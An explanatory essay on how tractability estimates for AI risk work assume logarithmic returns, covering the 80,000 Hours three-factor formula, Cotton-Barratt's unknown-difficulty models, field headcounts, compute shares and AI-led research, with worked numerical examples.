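# Logarithmic returns in tractability estimates for AI risk work

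## The three-factor model and the meaning of logarithmic returns

Work on a problem has logarithmic returns when each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of progress. Going from 100 researchers to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher adds a tenth as much progress in the larger field. People who estimate the value of AI safety work (research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe) often assume logarithmic returns, sometimes without saying so. The assumption is usually built into one number, the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve.

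Tractability estimates are for donors, researchers and governments who want to know how far extra work would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some health programmes have records of what earlier spending achieved, but there is no such record for preventing AI catastrophe, so people break the question into parts that they can at least guess at separately.

The best-known way of doing this comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and keeps a public list of the problems where it thinks additional people can do the most good. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) widened the list's coverage of AI, but the method behind the list is older. According to *ITN framework*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed a first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the large donor Open Philanthropy.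 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it.

### The formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has three factors. Scale is how much good would follow from solving the whole problem. Solvability, which most other writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. Written as ratios, they multiply to the quantity a donor or researcher wants:

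good done / extra unit of effort = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort / extra unit of effort)

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "share of problem solved" between the first two and "proportional increase in effort" between the last two, leaving the good done per extra unit, such as a dollar or a year of someone's work. If the problem already receives r units, one more unit is a proportional increase of 1/r, which is the neglectedness term.

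To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people work on the problem, that doubling that number would solve 10 per cent of it, and that solving all of it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. One more person is a thousandth of a doubling, so that person would solve about 0.01 per cent of the problem and lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

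Cotton-Barratt (2016), in the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, called the factorisation "mathematically trivial". It multiplies the value of extra work by terms that cancel, and is useful only because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Because it is an identity, it holds whatever the relation between effort and progress. In Thomas Kwa's example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, returns are roughly linear because the cost of hauling rubbish away is proportional to the amount hauled. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, thinks the three-factor model is the wrong framing for such a case. If each worker clears 0.01 per cent of a very large pile, doubling a crew of 100 clears another 1 per cent, and doubling a crew of 1,000 clears another 10 per cent. Neglectedness is ten times lower for the larger crew and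 tractability is ten times higher, so the product is still 0.01 per cent per worker. The formula gives the right answer for both crews, but the tractability figure for the small crew can't be used for the large one.

### What the logarithmic assumption adds

Let f(r) be the share of the problem solved once effort has reached r. A small extra unit of effort solves f′(r), the slope of the curve at that point. Multiplying and dividing by r gives

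f′(r) = r f′(r) × 1/r

so that tractability is r f′(r) and neglectedness is 1/r. Tractability in this sense is a number that generally changes as effort grows. For it to stay at some constant a, the slope must be f′(r) = a/r, and the only curves with that slope are f(r) = a ln r + c, where ln is the natural logarithm and c a constant. Logarithmic returns and constant tractability are therefore the same assumption.

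| Returns | f(r) | Effect of one more unit, f′(r) | Tractability, r f′(r) | Tractability after a tenfold rise in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | kr | k | kr | 10 times higher |
| Square root | k√r | k/(2√r) | k√r/2 | 3.2 times higher |
| Logarithmic | a ln r + c | a/r | a | unchanged |

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder 2022) derives the linear and logarithmic cases and concludes that a low level of existing work is a reason to add more only if returns diminish. Under linear returns, the thousandth worker achieves as much as the first, so a donor learns nothing about the effect of the next dollar from knowing that a problem is neglected.

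So the assumption can be false. One reply to Kwa's post gives a COVID vaccine early in the pandemic as a counterexample. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million could not have made an appreciable difference, because neither amount would pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

Separately from the formula, 80,000 Hours judges on its framework page that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". It is a little more guarded in a note in its career guide, *How to make a difference*, where it writes that a logarithmic relation "seems most plausible, and is most widely used", though returns might diminish faster or slightly slower. The guide compares a problem that receives $1 billion a year with one that receives $10 billion. Doubling the funding costs $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second,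 but both doublings produce the same proportional progress, say 10 per cent of the problem. The guide therefore uses the rule of thumb that progress is roughly ten times harder on a problem that already receives ten times the resources.

Similarly, Open Philanthropy has said that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default", according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a 2024 forum post. The post adds that in 2021 Open Philanthropy had used a gentler curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. On that curve, a tenfold rise in spending cuts the value of the next dollar to about 42 per cent of its previous value, compared with 10 per cent on a logarithmic curve.

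### Defining tractability by a doubling

In January 2016, *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (Wiblin, 2016) still described the framework as a qualitative checklist for use where cost-effectiveness calculations were impractical. Wiblin warned that the criteria overlap. A cause can be tractable because others have neglected it, so someone scoring both may count one advantage twice.

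In February 2017, 80,000 Hours (2017) replaced the qualitative score with the percentage of the problem that people should expect a doubling of resources to solve. That might be 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow. The organisation credited Cotton-Barratt's work and said that the change made the model mathematically clean, but conceded that the scores were still difficult to assign. The current rubric runs from 0.01 to 100 per cent. The two right-hand columns below follow from assuming that the gain per doubling stays fixed.

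| Solvability score | Share of the problem solved by a doubling | Doublings needed to solve all of it | Effort needed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 10% | 10 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1% | 100 | about 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

A score of 4 means that each doubling of resources solves 1 per cent of a problem, which implies that no conceivable amount of effort would solve all of it. About a thousand times the present resources would solve only 10 per cent. Kwa thinks humanity could do far better than that on most problems that are solvable at all, and so argues that most problems deserve a higher score. Kwa notes that this argument depends on returns being logarithmic.

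The percentages are expected values, so 80,000 Hours scores a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem the same as a guaranteed reduction of one tenth. This matters for AI, where a solution might arrive all at once or not at all, and the problem may never actually be "10 per cent solved".

### Logarithmic scores are a different thing

80,000 Hours also uses "logarithmic" in a second sense on the framework page, which is easy to confuse with the first. Because problems differ so widely, it scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the factors, since log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C.

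The invented example above can be scored this way. Removing 10 percentage points of extinction risk has a scale score of 16, a staff of 1,000 has a neglectedness score of 6, and 10 per cent per doubling has a solvability score of 6. The total is 28, which 80,000 Hours converts to a reduction in existential risk of 0.001 per cent for one extra person. That matches the direct multiplication. (80,000 Hours warns against leaning on such absolute figures and prefers comparisons, where it regards even a gap of 3 points, about 32-fold, as a close call.)

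The scoring scale can be used however returns behave. In the rubbish pile example, every worker clears the same amount, so the total score should stay the same as the crew grows. With 100 workers, the pile scores 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, and with 1,000 workers it scores 6 for each, so the total is 12 both times. If returns were logarithmic instead, solvability would stay at 4 while neglectedness dropped from 8 to 6, and the total would fall to 10. Whether solvability stays constant as the crew grows depends on the problem, not the scale.

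### Marginal and average effects

Dividing the gain per doubling by the number of people already at work, as in the example, gives the average effect of the next 1,000 people. It is slightly different from the marginal effect, which is what the very next person adds. If a doubling solves a share g, then a ln 2 = g on a logarithmic curve, and the marginal effect is

f′(r) = g / (r ln 2) ≈ 1.44 g/r

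If g is 10 per cent and 1,000 people are working on the problem, the next person solves 0.0144 per cent of it. Once the field has doubled, the newest person solves 0.0072 per cent, and the average over the doubling is 0.01 per cent. The first figure is 1.44 times the average. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in g, but two people with the same inputs can differ by that much just because one uses the first figure and the other uses the average.

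The marginal effect is misleading for large changes. If a government wants to raise the field from 1,000 people to 8,000, multiplying the marginal effect by 7,000 implies solving 101 per cent of the problem, which is impossible. On the logarithmic curve, the same increase is three doublings, which solve 30 per cent. The marginal figure suits a single researcher or a small donor, but anyone who would expand the whole field has to add up the gains along the curve.

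MacAskill and colleagues propose a measure, leverage, that divides the marginal worker's contribution by the average contribution of everyone needed to solve the problem. Under linear returns, leverage is always 1. For logarithmic returns, suppose progress begins at 100 people and each doubling of the field solves 10 per cent of the problem. Ten doublings, to 102,400 people, would solve it completely, so the average person contributes about 0.001 per cent of the solution. Someone who joins when the field has 1,000 people contributes nearly 15 times the average, and the last person to join contributes about a seventh of the average.

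Cotton-Barratt similarly distinguishes marginal from absolute priority, using the example of two gold deposits, one small and easy to dig, the other large and harder to dig. The first person should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which deposit has "higher priority" depends on whether one is assigning the next person or the whole workforce.

### Two readings of "per doubling"

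The definition of tractability is also ambiguous. In the introduction to its framework page, 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the problem a doubling would solve, but under the heading for solvability it asks what fraction of the *remaining* problem a doubling would solve. The rubric then goes back to the problem as defined under scale.

If each doubling solves a fixed share of the original problem, returns are logarithmic, and progress after n doublings is n × g. Kwa's arithmetic follows this reading, although one reader still had to ask whether "10 per cent" meant 10 percentage points. If each doubling solves a fixed share of what is left, the unsolved part after n doublings is (1 − g)ⁿ. In terms of effort, starting from r₀, that is

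unsolved share = (r/r₀)^(−α), with α = −log₂(1 − g)

This is a power law. When g is 10 per cent, α is about 0.152, so 1 per cent more effort always shrinks the remaining problem by about 0.15 per cent. Economists call such a figure an elasticity.

| Doublings | Effort, as a multiple of the start | Solved, at 10% of the original each time | Solved, at 10% of the remainder each time |
|---|---|---|---|
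| 1 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 30% | 27% |
| 5 | 32 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 65% |
| 20 | about 1 million | (finished at 10) | 88% |

The logarithmic curve can describe a problem only over some middle range of effort, because it has to stop at 100 per cent solved and the logarithm of zero effort is minus infinity. The power law approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. If catastrophe risk starts at 10 percentage points, ten doublings of effort reduce it to zero under the logarithmic curve and to about 3.5 points under the power law.

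The choice between the logarithmic curve and the power law hardly changes the estimated effect of one more researcher. If 1,000 people already work on the problem and all of it is still unsolved, the next researcher solves 0.0144 per cent of it on the logarithmic curve and 0.0152 per cent on the power law. Mixing the two in one calculation is a more likely source of error. Suppose the risk was once 20 percentage points and past work has halved it. A doubling that solves 10 per cent of the remainder removes 1 point. Multiplying the 10 per cent by the original 20 points would wrongly give 2 points instead of 1.

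## Deciding what counts as the problem and as effort

Estimating what doubling the effort would achieve requires first deciding which outcome to prevent and whose work to count. Two people who agree on every fact can still produce estimates that differ several-fold because they made these choices differently.

### Extinction, takeover or any catastrophe

"AI risk" can mean human extinction, a takeover in which AI systems permanently remove people from power, or any catastrophe in which AI plays a large part. The third meaning includes the first two, but neither of those includes the other, because a takeover could leave everyone alive and a person could use an obedient AI system to cause extinction.

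80,000 Hours advises people to define a problem's scope before scoring it, because narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. In the invented example below, 1,000 people work on AI takeover and 3,000 work on all other AI catastrophes. Each category carries 5 percentage points of risk, and doubling the number of people working on either would reduce its risk by a tenth.

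| Problem | Risk | Staff | Removed by a doubling | Effect of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5 points | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 1 in 200,000 |
| Other AI catastrophes | 5 points | 3,000 | 0.5 points | 1 in 600,000 |
| All AI catastrophes | 10 points | 4,000 | 1 point | 1 in 400,000 |
| Mismatched | 10 points | 1,000 | 1 point | 1 in 100,000 |

The first three rows are correct. The third gives the average effect of newcomers who spread across the field in the same proportions as the existing staff. The last row is wrong because it combines the risk of the broad problem with the staff of the narrow one. 80,000 Hours warns against this and says to assess scale and neglectedness as a pair. The mistake is easy to make when the risk and the staff count come from different publications.

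The risk figure also depends on how much future safety work it assumes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk would be 20 percentage points if the field stayed at 1,000 people, but expects it to grow to 8,000, with each doubling removing 10 per cent of the remaining risk. The forecast is then 14.6 points, and one more person in the larger field lowers the risk by about 1 in 550,000. Someone who starts from the same 14.6 points but divides the 10 per cent reduction among today's 1,000 people gets about 1 in 69,000, eight times too high.

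### Counting people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed count of the field. It gives 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations, which do research such as testing AI systems or studying how they work internally. It gives another 500 at 49 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures come from an intuitive guess for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

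The post estimates that technical staff grow by 21 per cent a year and other staff by about 30 per cent, doubling roughly every 3.6 and 2.6 years respectively. At those rates the total would have reached about 1,400 by September 2026. The growth rates are less reliable than the total because the author's model assigns each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety staff in the model from 2010 onwards. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400 people, which would imply growth of 40 per cent a year, but some of that increase comes from including more organisations.

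The total may also be too low. One reader noticed that the author kept revising past years upwards, and calculated that if the pattern continues, the 2025 total will end up 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, at about 1,650 to 2,200 people. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours also suspects an undercount, because the list covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them work on AI systems that might seek power.

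Suppose doubling the field lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point:

| Who counts | People | Effect of one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff only | 604 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Technical and other staff | 1,104 | 1 in 110,000 |
| The same, if the count misses half the field | 2,208 | 1 in 220,000 |
| "A few thousand", taken as 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

The answers differ fivefold, but a researcher's real effect doesn't depend on whom the estimator counts as a safety worker. If one more person lowers the risk by 1 in 110,000, the gain per doubling is about 0.55 percentage points for someone who counts only technical staff and 2.7 points for someone who counts 3,000 people. An estimate of the gain per doubling therefore makes sense only with the staff count its author assumed.

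A broad count can also hide a small group. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes this point about problems in general. For AI policy, Michael Dickens, in a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. If that ratio held for all 500 non-technical staff, there would be only 125 advocates. One more advocate would then increase the number of advocates by 0.8%, but the whole field of 1,100 people by only about 0.09%.

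Dickens argues that research reduces risk only when governments and companies adopt its recommendations. If so, doubling the number of researchers while keeping the number of advocates at 125 might achieve much less than doubling both. "Doubling the field" normally means keeping the same mix of work, so a donor who funds only one kind is not doubling the field in that sense.

### Dollars and computing power

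The 80,000 Hours rubric treats $100 million a year as equivalent to 1,000 full-time staff. If a problem's funding and staffing are unequal at that rate, the rubric uses the larger, so $10 billion and 1,000 people count as $10 billion.

For AI safety, funding and headcount seem to agree, though partly by luck. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, about what the rubric would predict for 1,100 people. But that funding figure leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff, while the headcount includes some of those staff.

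Doubling spending also may not double the number of researchers. If the cost of each researcher rises by 25 per cent at the same time, staff grows by only 60 per cent, which is about two thirds of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

Political spending could change the dollar total considerably. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major funding force before the US midterm elections. Leading the Future, an opposing committee, started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, roughly as much as a year of safety philanthropy. For someone who thinks regulation would reduce the risk, money spent against it makes the problem harder, so it should be counted as lowering the gain per doubling and not as effort on the problem. The same goes for lobbying by AI companies,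 which Dickens considers mostly counterproductive even though the companies fund a lot of safety research.

Computing power is the newest unit of effort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 per cent of the company's research and development computing in one week of July. Safety effort in this unit would double if that share rose to 12 per cent, or if the company doubled its total research computing and kept the share at 6 per cent, even if nobody joined the safety team.

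According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic cautions against reading the share as a measure of total safety effort, since safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model. Better records would help only partly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job and separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. But "everything else" includes serving customers, so it is not a total for safety.

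### A year's effort or the running total

A field of 1,100 people produces 1,100 researcher-years of work in a year, so one more researcher-year adds 1 part in 1,100 to that year's effort. If the field will have built up 15,000 researcher-years by the time its results are needed, the same extra year adds only 1 part in 15,000 to the total. If a doubling of effort solves 10 per cent of the problem, the extra year solves about 0.009 per cent on the first count and 0.0007 per cent on the second, so the first estimate is nearly 14 times the second.

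Doubling one year's effort takes 1,100 extra researcher-years, while doubling the total effort to date takes 15,000, so it would be odd to expect 10 per cent from each.

Counting people and counting researcher-years give the same share for someone who stays the whole time. A field that stayed at 1,100 people would take 13.6 years to build up 15,000 researcher-years, and a person who worked throughout would supply 1 in 1,100 of them. That is a fair share for a career spanning the whole period, but it is a mistake to credit it to a single year of work.

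The 15,000 also has to include work that nobody has done yet. If the field had always grown by 21 per cent a year and reached 1,100 people in 2025, its running total at the end of that year would be about 6,300. It would pass 15,000 in 2030. (With steady growth, the yearly effort and the running total double at the same pace, so the choice between them matters much less for tracking the whole field than for estimating the effect of one person.)

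Researchers can count effort as a running total or per year, and the better choice depends on how long the work stays useful. A published method for training safer models remains available, so it makes sense to include the work behind it in a running total. But people have to repeat tests for each new model, and last year's tests may be of little use. The 80,000 Hours rubric uses annual spending and current staff, so a gain per doubling taken from it refers to a doubling of yearly effort.

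### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, the work of groups that consciously focus on a problem, from indirect effort, the work of people who make progress on it without setting out to. For example, it thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Because indirect effort is hard to measure, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort. It assigns a lower solvability score where much of the work is indirect, because other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches, so doubling the direct effort solves less of the problem.

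The same AI company can do both direct and indirect work on the problem. A team's research into whether models might deceive their developers is direct effort. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably because customers want it contributes indirect effort, which might still reduce the risk. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* includes company teams that work full-time on technical safety or on understanding models' inner workings. It acknowledges that many other employees may work on safety some of the time. Even the dedicated teams are hard to count, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, not 30.

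Staff at government institutes need to be sorted the same way. Those who test whether a model could escape human control count as direct effort on takeover. Those who test whether it helps criminals commit fraud do not, though they might count under a broader definition of AI catastrophe.

To see how the correction works, suppose 1,000 people work directly on the problem and indirect work is worth another 3,000. Suppose also that doubling the combined effort of 4,000 would solve 10 per cent. Doubling only the direct staff raises the combined effort to 5,000, which is 0.32 of a doubling and solves 3.2 per cent:

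gain = 10% × log₂(5,000/4,000) ≈ 3.2%

An estimator can therefore use 3.2 per cent with 1,000 people, which gives 0.0032 per cent per extra person, or 10 per cent with 4,000 people, which gives 0.0025 per cent. The two results are close, as 80,000 Hours says they should be, and differ only because the second averages over a larger expansion. Using 10 per cent with 1,000 people gives 0.01 per cent, which is three to four times too high.

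The correction also means that returns that are logarithmic in total effort are not logarithmic in direct effort alone. If indirect effort stays at 3,000, the next doubling of direct staff, from 2,000 people to 4,000, solves 4.9 per cent of the problem, and the one after that solves 6.5 per cent, because each doubling raises total effort by a larger proportion than the last. Assuming a constant gain per doubling of direct staff would therefore understate what a large expansion of the direct field achieves.

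### Research done by AI systems

The staff counts above all leave out work by AI systems, which is now substantial. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

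According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did. The 26 per cent figure therefore comes from a model's grading of tasks, and it covers all of the company's AI research, most of which isn't about safety.

Even so, suppose the same share held for safety research and people kept doing as much work as before. If AI does a share s of all the work, the total work is 1/(1 − s) times the human work.

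| Share done by AI | Total, as a multiple of human work | Doublings added | Solved, at 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 26% | 1.35 | 0.43 | 4% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 | 66% |

Claude's share of the work rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months. The technical safety field, growing at 21 per cent a year, needs about a year and a half to add as much effort through hiring. If AI's share reached 90 per cent, then by this calculation a third of the problem would be solved without any new researchers.

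That is hard to accept at face value, partly because nobody knows how to convert AI work into researcher-years. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research task for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 per cent of a measured performance gap. Two people closed 23 per cent in a week. If each person worked 40 hours, the agents put in about ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap. The experiment also covered a single task with a clear score, which much of safety research lacks.

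More labour need not speed up progress proportionally, either. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double in speed. That is about 2.3 doublings of labour for one doubling in the speed of progress. Both estimates concern AI research in general, and the relation could be different for safety research.

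Whether an old estimate of the gain per doubling still holds depends on how AI work combines with human work. Suppose someone assumed that doubling a field of 1,100 people would solve 10 per cent of the problem, and AI now does 90 per cent of the research. If each researcher directs a fixed amount of AI work, doubling the researchers doubles the total work and still solves 10 per cent. But if the AI work would go on regardless, another 1,100 people raise the total from the equivalent of 11,000 people to 12,100 and solve only 1.4 per cent. The work that Claude led in August 2026 still needed human supervisors, which is some reason to think that more people could direct more of it, though that reason weakens as AI systems need less supervision.

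## Two derivations of logarithmic returns

The usual reasons for expecting returns to effort to be logarithmic come from essays that Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2014 and early 2015, which contain two separate arguments. The first is about a single problem that could turn out to be easy or extremely hard, and describes what people should expect before they know how hard it is. The second is about a field that contains many problems, and describes progress that people should actually see.

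### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing a concrete description of human values. Nobody could say, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much work either would take. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but people could estimate its cost fairly well because it means repeating a known task many times.

In the model, each problem has a difficulty D. Effort below D achieves nothing, and reaching D solves the whole problem. The model ignores luck and differences between researchers, but Cotton-Barratt thinks including them would not change expectations by much.

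Suppose someone is sure that D lies between x and y, and gives equal probability to every doubling in that range. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior, where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. The probability that D falls within a small step at effort z is then proportional to 1/z, and adding up the steps from x to z gives

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

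If x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is 10 million, the chance that the problem has been solved is 25 per cent by 10,000 researcher-years, 50 per cent by 100,000 and 75 per cent by a million. Each doubling of researcher-years within the range adds 7.5 percentage points. Returns are logarithmic only in expectation, because the problem goes from unsolved to solved in one step.

The slope of this curve is 1/(z ln(y/x)), so one more researcher-year at 10,000 has a 1 in 92,000 chance of being the one that succeeds. That is how the chance looks before anyone starts. If people have already spent 10,000 researcher-years and failed, they know that D is higher than that. Dividing the slope by the probability of having failed, ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), gives

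chance that the next unit succeeds, after failing so far = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

The chance is now 1 in 69,000. It is higher because failure has ruled out the easiest quarter of the range.

Someone who knows even less might be unable to name x and y. Cotton-Barratt uses a Pareto distribution for that case. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had proposed this distribution in *Predicting AGI* to predict when researchers would know how much work remained to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

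One of their justifications starts from the idea that success has the same chance at every moment, but nobody knows what that chance is. The longer people fail, the lower they should put it. Applied to effort, the chance that the next unit succeeds after z units of failure is

α/z

where α, the shape parameter, is higher for problems that people expect to be easier. The probability that the problem is still unsolved then falls in proportion to z^(−α). This is the earlier power law, where solving 10 per cent of the *remaining* problem with each doubling gives an α of about 0.152.

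| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, log-uniform up to 10 million | The same chance, Pareto with α = 0.152 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 1 million | 30% | 10% |
| 5 million | 100% | 10% |

At 10,000 researcher-years the two models are almost interchangeable. They diverge as effort approaches y, because someone with the log-uniform prior is certain of success before 10 million researcher-years. The 100 per cent in the last row results entirely from the choice of 10 million as the limit, and someone who had spent 5 million researcher-years without success would probably raise it.

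Under the Pareto model, the work still to come grows with the work already done. If α is above 1, the expected further effort is z/(α − 1), so at α = 2 a problem still unsolved after 10,000 researcher-years should take another 10,000 on average. If α is 0.152, the expected further effort is infinite, and even a 50 per cent chance of success takes a total of about 96 times the effort so far. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the converse, that if the expected remaining life of something is always proportional to its age, its lifetime follows a power law.

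Cotton-Barratt suggests that the log-uniform model may be easier to use, since people can more readily name the largest plausible difficulty than a shape parameter. He concedes that both models allow some chance of success at any moment, although another $100 clearly won't produce a working fusion reactor today. He replies that extra money matters mainly because it brings the eventual solution forward, so its value depends little on the chance of success today.

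### From a chance of success to tractability

To put a value on that chance, Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, imagines a sole funder who can spend one more dollar on research now or invest it for a year and spend it then. By the end of next year the total amount of research is the same either way. The only gain from spending now is a chance, k/z, of having the solution a year earlier. If B is the benefit of having it for that year, the gain is

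B × 1/z × k

which the funder compares with a year's interest on the dollar. The three terms match scale, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and he took the match as some evidence that the model is robust.

By the same comparison, a sole funder should stop adding money once total spending reaches about 2.4 times the yearly benefit of a solution, assuming 3 per cent interest and k = 0.072.

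The log-uniform model gives a value for k. If p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total effort reaches y, then

k = p / ln(y/z)

The gain per doubling is k ln 2, which equals p / log₂(y/z). This is the chance of success by the time effort reaches some level, divided by the number of doublings needed to reach that level. For example, if someone sees a 50 per cent chance of success before effort reaches 1,000 times today's level, which takes about ten doublings, the gain per doubling is about 5 per cent.

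| Chance of success by effort y | y as a multiple of effort so far | k | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.217 | 15% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.109 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.072 | 5% |
| 50% | 1 million | 0.036 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.5% |

Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. The required effort enters only through a logarithm, so making the problem 100,000 times harder, from the first row to the fourth, cuts the gain only to a sixth. But p is outside the logarithm, so cutting it to a tenth cuts the gain to a tenth. A perpetual motion machine has almost no tractability because p is almost zero. For AI safety, disagreement about whether the problem can be solved at all can therefore change the estimate far more than disagreement about how many researchers it would take.

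People can also use the formula to check whether their beliefs are log-uniform. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance of success by 1,000 times today's effort should also give 25 per cent by about 32 times. If they would give only 5 per cent by that point, more of the probability lies at higher levels of effort, and 5 per cent per doubling overstates the chance of success from the next doubling. Cotton-Barratt multiplies k by a correction factor, θ, for such cases. His example is sending people to other stars, which may be possible but clearly won't happen soon.

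### The fusion example

Most donors fund problems that others also fund. Suppose others already spend R a year on the problem, their spending grows at a rate f, and one donor's dollar doesn't change what they do. Total effort then grows by the same percentage every year. Under the log-uniform model, the chance of success is therefore the same every year, about pf/ln(y/z).

If success comes in a given year, an extra dollar from today will have brought it forward by 1 divided by that year's spending, measured in years. For example, if others are spending $5 billion a year by then, the dollar saves one five-billionth of a year. Later years count for less because spending is higher by then, and adding them all up multiplies today's figure, B/R, by about 1/f. The growth rate then cancels:

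benefit per extra dollar ≈ B × 1/R × p/ln(y/z)

Cotton-Barratt tries this on nuclear fusion with rough figures. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is today. Since ln 100 is about 4.6,

0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6) ≈ 22

so each extra dollar brings society about $22. He takes this as a sign that the world may be spending too little on fusion and that someone should do a more careful calculation. If the 50 per cent chance requires 10,000 times today's total instead of 100, the answer halves to $11. If the chance is 5 per cent instead of 50, it falls to about $2.

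The calculation divides by yearly spending, although the sole funder's formula divides by the running total. With spending growing at 5 per cent a year, the total so far would be about $100 billion, and the sole funder's formula would give only $1.09 per dollar. The two answers are consistent. The $1.09 is the benefit of doing a dollar's research one year earlier. A dollar that nobody would otherwise have spent keeps the field slightly ahead in every later year as well, by an amount that shrinks by about 5 per cent a year, and $1.09 divided by 0.05 is about $22. (Cotton-Barratt also counts the money that other funders save when the solution arrives sooner. With 3 per cent interest, and each dollar saved worth 80 cents to the donor, that adds about 14 cents here.)

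Applying the fusion formula directly to AI risk assumes that a late solution is still worth having. A fusion reactor that arrives in 2080 produces power from then on, but a method for controlling dangerous AI systems is worth much less if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control. With a fixed deadline, an extra researcher-year helps only if it brings total effort up to D in time. The chance of that is p/(Z ln(y/z)), where Z is the field's total effort by the deadline.

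### A field of many problems

Cotton-Barratt's other argument is about areas that contain many separate problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of policies. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average as valuable as easier ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the rest.

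Suppose a field has ten problems that take 1 researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve ten problems after 10 researcher-years, twenty after 110, thirty after 1,110 and all forty after 11,110. Total effort must grow roughly tenfold for each further ten problems solved, so returns are logarithmic. Researchers can also track their progress by counting the problems they have solved.

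The result could depend on the order in which people tackle the problems, so Cotton-Barratt considers three orders.

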